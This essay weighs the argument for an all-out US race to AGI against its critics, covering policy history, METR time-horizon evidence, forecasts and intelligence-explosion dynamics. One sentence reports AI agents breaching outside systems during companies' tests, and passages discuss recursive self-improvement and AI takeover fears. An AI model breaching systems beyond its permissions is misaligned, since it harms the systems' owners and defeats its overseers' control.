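# Winning the race to artificial general intelligence: the case for all-out investment and the case against it

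## The argument that the first country to build AGI will stay ahead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several American companies are trying to build it, and some strategists in and around Washington believe that the first country to have it will gain an advantage that others may never overcome. They conclude that the United States should put everything it can into building AGI before China does.

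Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls these people sprinters. His paper *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps, of which sprinters are the one that expects AGI soon and expects it to be decisive. He includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and some national-security people, such as Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on technology. Judging by people's public actions, he finds few sprinters in China, though he counts the AI company DeepSeek as an important exception.

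Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly, one sector at a time, with no AGI by 2030 and possibly none ever. They think the country that uses AI best will come out ahead, whoever trained the best model. Webster considers them the dominant camp among experts in both countries, and his examples include the China specialists Kyle Chan, Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the present enthusiasm to the dot-com bubble. Webster counts Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus among them, all prominent critics of companies' claims about AI.

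Webster sided with the marathoners "for now", because he thought AGI unlikely in the near term and wanted a policy that Washington could scale up or down. But he agreed that the United States should "go all-out" if the sprinters are right about the technology, so most of the dispute is over whether their premises are true.

### The steps of the argument

Sprinters seldom set their case out in order. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

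1. AGI is near, a matter of years rather than decades.
2. A lead in AGI grows and holds, because the country in front uses its AI to build better AI faster than others can copy it.
3. The lead gives its holder decisive military or economic power.
4. The holder can make that power permanent.
5. A rival is racing for AGI already, or soon will.
6. Therefore a state should invest all-out in getting there first.

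The premises can fail separately, and each failure weakens the conclusion in a different way. If AGI is thirty years off, a crash program today buys chips that will be obsolete long before they matter. If rivals can copy a new system within weeks, being first gives a lead of only a few weeks. If there is no rival, the leader can go at whatever pace it likes. Doubts also compound, so someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 percent (0.8⁵). A one-in-three chance of permanent subjection might still justify a very large effort, so this arithmetic does not refute the case for all-out investment, but it does show how much confidence its advocates need in each premise.

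The conclusion also does not follow from the five premises alone. Even if all five are true, all-out investment makes sense only if the extra money speeds up this country's progress relative to its rival's, and if the haste does not ruin the benefits of building AGI first, for example by producing an AI that nobody can control.

### AGI, superintelligence and kinds of advantage

Authors on this subject define AGI in different ways. Webster defines it as human-level intelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China, used a more demanding definition in 2024. As the government-technology outlet MeriTalk reported it, that definition covers systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".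 The first part describes AGI, but the quoted part is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because the most dramatic claims in this debate are about superintelligence. To get from AGI to those claims, supporters of all-out investment have to assume an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. A reader can believe that AGI is close and still doubt that such an explosion would follow.

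The argument holds that the winner would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one sufficient for "complete world domination". The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways of getting it. A superintelligence might cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattack, or it might improve itself until whoever controls it has a scientific lead that nobody can close. Wang doubts that either would give the United States a monopoly, because he thinks Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind American ones. An advantage that isn't decisive immediately may therefore never become decisive.

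Leverage, which is weaker than domination, is the ability to get concessions from others by offering or withholding something, or by threatening them. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as one power's dominance or one set of values, has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Webster's account of the sprinters includes a modest version of the claim, in which AGI gives Washington "enduring leverage", and an extreme one, in which whoever gets it first "will very likely become the permanent superpower".

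It is quite possible to accept leverage and reject lock-in. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, includes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. That lead gives Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing in matters such as trade and AI governance. Yet when American companies release major new models that year, China has to wait only until 2029 or 2030 for similar capabilities. In the meantime the United States has something to offer or withhold. Afterwards it needs something newer that China lacks, or the leverage is gone. Anthropic does expect the lead to feed itself, since more computing power allows more experiments and so better algorithms. But a lead that must be renewed every year or two is a long way from permanent dominance. (When the company writes of the chance to "lock in" such a lead, it means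 securing it, not making it irreversible.)

A country can also have a decisive advantage without achieving lock-in. It might be able to dominate all the others for three years, choose not to, and then lose the ability.

### From a philosopher's term to a government slogan

In Wang's account of Bostrom's idea, a laboratory could hold the decisive advantage as easily as a state. The fear of China arose separately, from a plan China's State Council published in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles took notice immediately, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The two ideas came together under President Biden. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it became popular in American policy circles to believe that AGI was imminent,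 that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest popular version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He held that superintelligence would bring military dominance even over a nuclear-armed rival, that a lead of "mere months" might be enough, and that a dictator with superintelligence could remove every historical threat to his rule. He was more careful about China than many who came after him. He expected an all-out Chinese attempt to build AGI "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and wanted the United States to plan on that basis, but he did not claim that the attempt had already begun.

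Five months later, in November 2024, the USCC made a similar case to Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, a reference to the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the report in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). At the time, both parties were keen to outcompete China, and neither Congress nor the new Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

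The administration adopted the language of racing in July 2025, when it published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing, also quotes the line that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". According to Transformer, most of the plan is about increasing adoption through removing regulations, building infrastructure faster and getting government agencies to buy AI. These measures suit a long competition more than a short race to AGI, so the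 plan's title doesn't prove that Washington has accepted the argument that the first country to build AGI will stay ahead.

### Wanting a lead and wanting an all-out race

Webster counts Amodei as a sprinter. Anthropic's paper urges the government to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centers, deter "distillation attacks" (in which a laboratory trains its own model on outputs harvested from a rival's), and promote exports of American AI, but it does not call for a Manhattan Project. The aim is a lead of one to two years. The company warns that in a "neck-and-neck" contest, firms would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also objects to the word "race" because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line".

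Aschenbrenner also fears a close contest, and he wants a lead for much the same reason. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion making sure that its systems were safe, but that with a two-month lead it would not have time. He goes further in calling for a larger effort and in believing that the survival of the free world is at stake. Someone can want a lead without also wanting a sprint, because slowing the other side down can provide part of the lead, which can then be used to pause for safety work.

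The difference became clear in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow its development of AI, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pledge to do so and paused training of its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of their agents breaching outside systems during tests. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", but on September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies on the safety of frontier models, the most capable that exist. Two of the three executives Webster had named as sprinters now led companies that had committed, at least in words, to going more slowly.

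The USCC also seems to have shifted its position. Its 2025 report gave prominence to quantum technology and put AI in brackets, saying that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper published in March, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, but its argument is compatible with seeing the race as a marathon. It argues that China's factories generate industrial data that rivals lack, so China may build an advantage in AI even if American controls keep it from training the largest models.

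USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18. The AI chapter covers China's attempt to control the whole production chain, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's recommendations, and the ones it describes on AI are defensive. The Commission wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are free to download) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to prove that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI program, but it does not list all thirty recommendations. The omission is therefore fair evidence that the Manhattan Project proposal is no longer the top recommendation, and weak evidence that the Commission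 has dropped it.

### Who gains from the story of a race

Critics argue that the race story is popular because people profit from telling it. Transformer's article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. According to the New Yorker, Altman was seeking billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI as early as 2017. He told intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, a claim that one official came to regard as a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the government asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and tied every request to the rivalry,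 including one for looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Google's reply. Shortly after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

Webster concedes the conflict of interest but says it does not settle the question. He argues that the sprinters still deserve a hearing because people like Buchanan reached the same view through technical judgment and wariness of Beijing, and because AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts forecast.

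He is right about the logic. His choice of Buchanan as a witness is open to some doubt, because Transformer places Buchanan in a circle of officials with ties to a Georgetown research center. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded that center and, under a new name, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Companies' interests also lead them to support opposite policies. Anthropic invokes the contest with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. These motives explain why so many companies use the slogan, but not whether a lead in AGI would last.

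The critics' second charge, that the story is false about China, is better supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its current Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state program to build AGI at scale would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims more bluntly that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

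However, Webster mentions that Julian Gewirtz, another China specialist, has suggested Beijing may be pursuing AGI in secret. Nobody can rule that out from public documents, but the suggestion is not evidence that it is happening. The claim that China is already sprinting towards AGI looks weak on the public evidence. Advocates of all-out investment can fall back on Aschenbrenner's forecast that China will start once it sees what is at stake. This is harder to dismiss, partly because loud American talk of a race could help make it true.

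## Whether AGI is near enough to sprint for

A sprint takes money from everything else, so a country can afford one only if AGI is close. Webster writes that sprinters want Washington to rank AI above every other long-term investment in national security, which could mean cutting back or even scrapping its next-generation fighter and attack submarine. A country could probably tolerate those cuts for three years. After twenty years, its older ships and aircraft would have worn out with nothing to replace them. Webster also warns that China could use a failed American bet to secure its industrial dominance. He puts the cost of such a failure at hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, Washington spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025.

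AGI could also come too soon for a sprint to help. If it arrives next year, most of the power plants and data centers a government starts funding today will open too late to affect who builds it first. A public crash program therefore makes most sense if AGI is far enough off for new construction to finish in time, and close enough that the country can keep up the effort until it comes.

### METR's time horizon

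The best-known evidence that AGI is near is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). The chart tracks the 50% time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

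METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half.

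A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

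METR (2026) published these figures in January with version 1.1 of its task suite:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon of the best models has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

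The test ran short of hard tasks soon afterwards. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model solves nearly every task, too few failures remain to show where its limit lies. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

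Readings below that limit are also rough. When METR changed its tasks for version 1.1, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. In March 2026 METR corrected a further mistake that had affected its figures. The rate of growth is steadier than the individual readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

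The same multiple on the chart is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason to discount some of the growth in the years after GPT-4, when models were passing through that easier range, but not the growth since early 2025.

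### Whether benchmark gains measure useful work

Skeptics such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Marcus put more weight on how slowly AI has spread in the real world than on test scores. METR acknowledges that its tests differ from real work in several ways that support the skeptics. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. The human completion times it uses for comparison come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the project. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

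One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right.

In November 2026 METR tried to measure this kind of judgment in a new round of tests of publicly available models, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tasks were longer and more open-ended than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models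 to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

The most direct challenge to the chart uses data from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam analyzed figures that OpenAI and Google released on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual bar, the models completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's.

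Part of that gap arises because METR timed outsiders, and an expert may do a task up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times too high. At a doubling every four months, AI would make up that difference in about eight months. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, which matters more for the date of AGI. This finding covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern lasts, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

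Gregory Lewis describes a related weakness of benchmarks in general in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), where "y" means the vertical axis of a chart. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. A small rise in score could accompany a huge gain in real ability or almost none. METR tried to supply a meaningful scale by using human time, but Fithian's result shows that this only partly succeeds.

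### What the forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the shortest detailed forecasts. Its first milestone on the path to AGI is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had revised his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80 percent success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

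Nobody knows what the right threshold is. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called this a huge weakness of the method and added that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, so a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling.

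On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

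That is a large revision to base on one report. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry and might have made modeling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

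Others who take short timelines seriously did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thought that any plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027 is a bad plan, which is a fair objection to an all-out sprint. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even most people who fear an AI takeover thought the extreme dangers were more likely a few years away than a few months.

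A rough calculation shows how much the argument over useful work affects the date. Suppose that an automated coder needs an 80 percent horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon on METR's tasks as four hours in early 2026. From there, the horizon has to grow 500-fold, which is nine doublings. At four months each, that takes three years and gives a date of early 2029. Starting instead from Naam's figure of 16 minutes on OpenAI's real work in the autumn of 2026, it takes about 13 doublings, which gives early 2031. If real-work horizons double only every seven months, the date moves to 2034. (A lower threshold would bring all these dates forward, and there is a case for one on real work, where experts set the times.)

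On these assumptions, AGI will arrive in 2027 only if growth speeds up well beyond the recent trend, presumably because AI accelerates its own development. It will be decades away only if growth slows sharply or if AGI depends on something that longer coding tasks do not measure. The latter is plausible, because an automated coder is not AGI and the failures in METR's November tests were failures of judgment.

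### How the predictions of 2025 have fared

Recent evidence supported Webster when he called AGI unlikely in the near term in August 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps fast enough for an eight-hour time horizon by that summer. GPT-5 came out in August, and METR estimated its time horizon at the time to be a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

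Nine months later, METR's suite could no longer reliably measure the best model. Forecasters who had overestimated the speed of progress in 2025 were now underestimating it. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project calculates from METR's estimates that the factor at Anthropic is already about 1.7.

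The marathoners' main prediction, that there will be no AGI by 2030, still has years to run. Their expectation of uneven progress has held up well, since AI is better at coding than at judgment. The skeptics' forecast that AGI is decades away has not failed either, but it has become harder to defend, because it would be right only if a strong trend broke or proved largely irrelevant. The sprinters have a mixed record too. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can handle by more than a hundredfold. But its authors calculate that AI's speed-up of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario.

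Anyone who shared Webster's view in 2025 should now give more weight to AGI arriving within ten years. That is a stronger reason to prepare for a sprint than to start one, because the evidence for the earliest dates comes mostly from coding benchmarks and from data that Anthropic has not made public.

### What it would mean to be first

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive, since there may be no single moment of arrival. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no endpoint like the planting of a flag on the Moon, which clearly ended the space race. Dangerous capabilities accumulate one after another, and a country that gets ahead in weapons research usually has only a temporary advantage.

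Jan Krikke, a journalist writing in Asia Times, argues that the United States has organized its strategy around a goal, AGI, that it cannot define or measure. Some researchers use the term to mean human-level performance at every cognitive task, others the automation of the most valuable work, and others the capacity for original scientific discovery. Sam Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term". Krikke expects AI to resemble electricity, which no country owned and which changed the world through decades of engineering and use.

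Uneven progress makes it harder to identify a winner. If American models became better than any human at writing software while Chinese ones became better at running factories, each country would be first at something, and no definition of AGI would settle which had won. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the prospect of AGI seriously, but its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) allows that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable".

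Supporters of a sprint can answer that their case depends on whether some capability would have a large strategic effect and who gets it first, not on an agreed definition of AGI. The usual candidate is the automation of AI research, because a country that achieved it might pull further ahead in everything else. Arbel and Tokson also single out self-improving AI as a potential case for a durable lead, though they doubt that its returns would be large enough. The AI Futures Project's milestones show that such a threshold can be fairly concrete. One depends on whether a company would sooner give up its human researchers or its AI, which can be answered without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

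This reply deals with the problem of definition, but a government would still have trouble telling when anyone had crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, and its share of the work is growing gradually. The change is also largely hidden from outsiders. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company has not released the models behind the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

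Washington might therefore keep sprinting after an American company had reached AGI, or fail to notice that a Chinese company had. CNAS recommends that the government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems. Such monitoring would cost much less than a crash program, and without it a government would not know when to start or stop sprinting.

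## Whether a small lead grows or is copied away

Suppose an American company builds AGI four months before a Chinese one. Whether those months matter depends on how much AI improves in that time, and on whether the Chinese company has to repeat the American work or can copy it. Supporters of all-out investment believe the leader's AI would help it advance faster than anyone could follow. Critics expect the follower to catch up through published research, spying and the leader's own products.

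### What four months are worth

If AI improves at a steady exponential rate, a lead stays the same size in proportion. Suppose the capability of the leader's AI doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon. After t months it is 2^(t/4) times its starting level. A follower on the same path four months later is at 2^((t−4)/4) times that level, which is half the leader's capability. In ten years the follower will still be at half, and it will still reach each level four months after the leader.

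For the lead to grow, progress has to accelerate. One formula for accelerating growth is A = 1/(T − t), where A is the leader's level at time t, in months, and T is the date at which A would become infinite. Each doubling takes half of the time left before T, so a leader twelve months from T doubles its level in six months, then in three, then in six weeks. A follower four months behind is at 1/(T − t + 4), so the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is 1 + 4/(T − t), which rises as t approaches T.

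| Time left before T | Leader's level | Follower's level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/12 | 1/16 | 1.33 |
| 4 months | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1 | 1/5 | 5 |

A year before T, the lead gives a smaller advantage in capability than it would under steady growth, because AI is still improving more slowly. In the last month before T, it gives a much larger advantage, even though the follower is no further behind in time.

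No AI will become infinitely capable, so growth of this shape has to stop before T. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) traces the limit to the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to help build the next. To reach infinity by a fixed date, AI would have to go through infinitely many generations before then. This is mathematically possible if each generation takes half as long as the last, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to only 1. If generation times shrink more slowly, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, the total has no limit and AI never reaches infinity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to almost nothing. AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better version of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and a successor to the machines that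 print today's chips could take decades.

The sprinters' argument doesn't require capability to reach infinity at T, though. Ord gives the example of an AI whose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. It follows the curve e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity. On that curve, a leader with a four-month head start is 2.2 times as capable as its follower in month four and 55 times as capable in month twelve. Even a one-off speed-up would make a short lead valuable. If AI came to improve ten times as fast and then held that pace, the four-month doubling time would shrink to about 12 days, and a four-month lead would equal ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand.

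The leader's advantage lasts only as long as the growth does. Ord finds it plausible that progress in an intelligence explosion would speed up as AI took over the research, continue exponentially at machine speed, and then level off as it ran into the limits of chips, algorithms or training data. Once the leader levels off, a follower on the same path reaches the same plateau a few months later and the gap closes, though Ord leaves open whether every explosion would have to end at the same height. The leader would have an enormous advantage for a while, but would have to use it before the follower caught up.

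The ratios also depend on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system, but exponentially in the odds of beating a given player, and that neither description is more correct than the other. Doubling the odds always adds the same number of Elo points. The lag in months is the same on both scales, so it is the safer figure to compare, though a government cannot learn from it what the leader could do with the time.

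The formulas' least realistic assumptions are that the follower makes every discovery for itself and has the same resources as the leader. A real follower can copy the leader's discoveries, which shortens the lag, but it may also have fewer chips, which lengthens it.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Progress would accelerate if AI did the research that improves AI. The fastest version of this intelligence explosion needs only better software, because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and build.

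Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the condition for such an explosion. Automated researchers are programs, so when the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much further improvement the larger workforce produces. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but if it is below one, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

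Suppose that twice as many researchers make equally hard discoveries exactly twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as long as the one before if r is 0.5, about 11 percent less time if r is 1.2, and about 28 percent less if r is 1.9.

The last two values come from research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI had taken over all of the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They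 also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper isn't independent confirmation of those two authors' earlier work.

Other things could easily get in the way. Chan and colleagues concede that a large training run can take three months or more, that some research tasks may resist automation, and that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Data is less of a problem in AI research, where an AI can quickly test whether a change to the software works, than in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive.

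### The limit set by computing power

Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments. If the number of chips stayed the same, a million automated researchers with good ideas would have to wait to test them.

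It is unclear how badly this would slow them down. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Researchers might avoid needing more by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating, as they already do to some extent. But some algorithms work well only at large scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only until there isn't enough computing power to exploit them, and capability then stagnates until more chips arrive.

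A shortage of chips makes an explosion less likely, but it can still cause a lead to grow. Suppose the leader's AI is twice as capable as its rival's and doubles in capability every four months, while the rival has fewer chips and its AI doubles every six. At first, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's starting level. Two years later, the leader's AI is eight times as capable as the rival's, and the rival needs 18 months to catch up to that level. The lead grows because the leader improves faster, even though neither side's doubling time gets shorter. Supporters of chip export controls want this outcome.

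### How much AI contributed in 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of it had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

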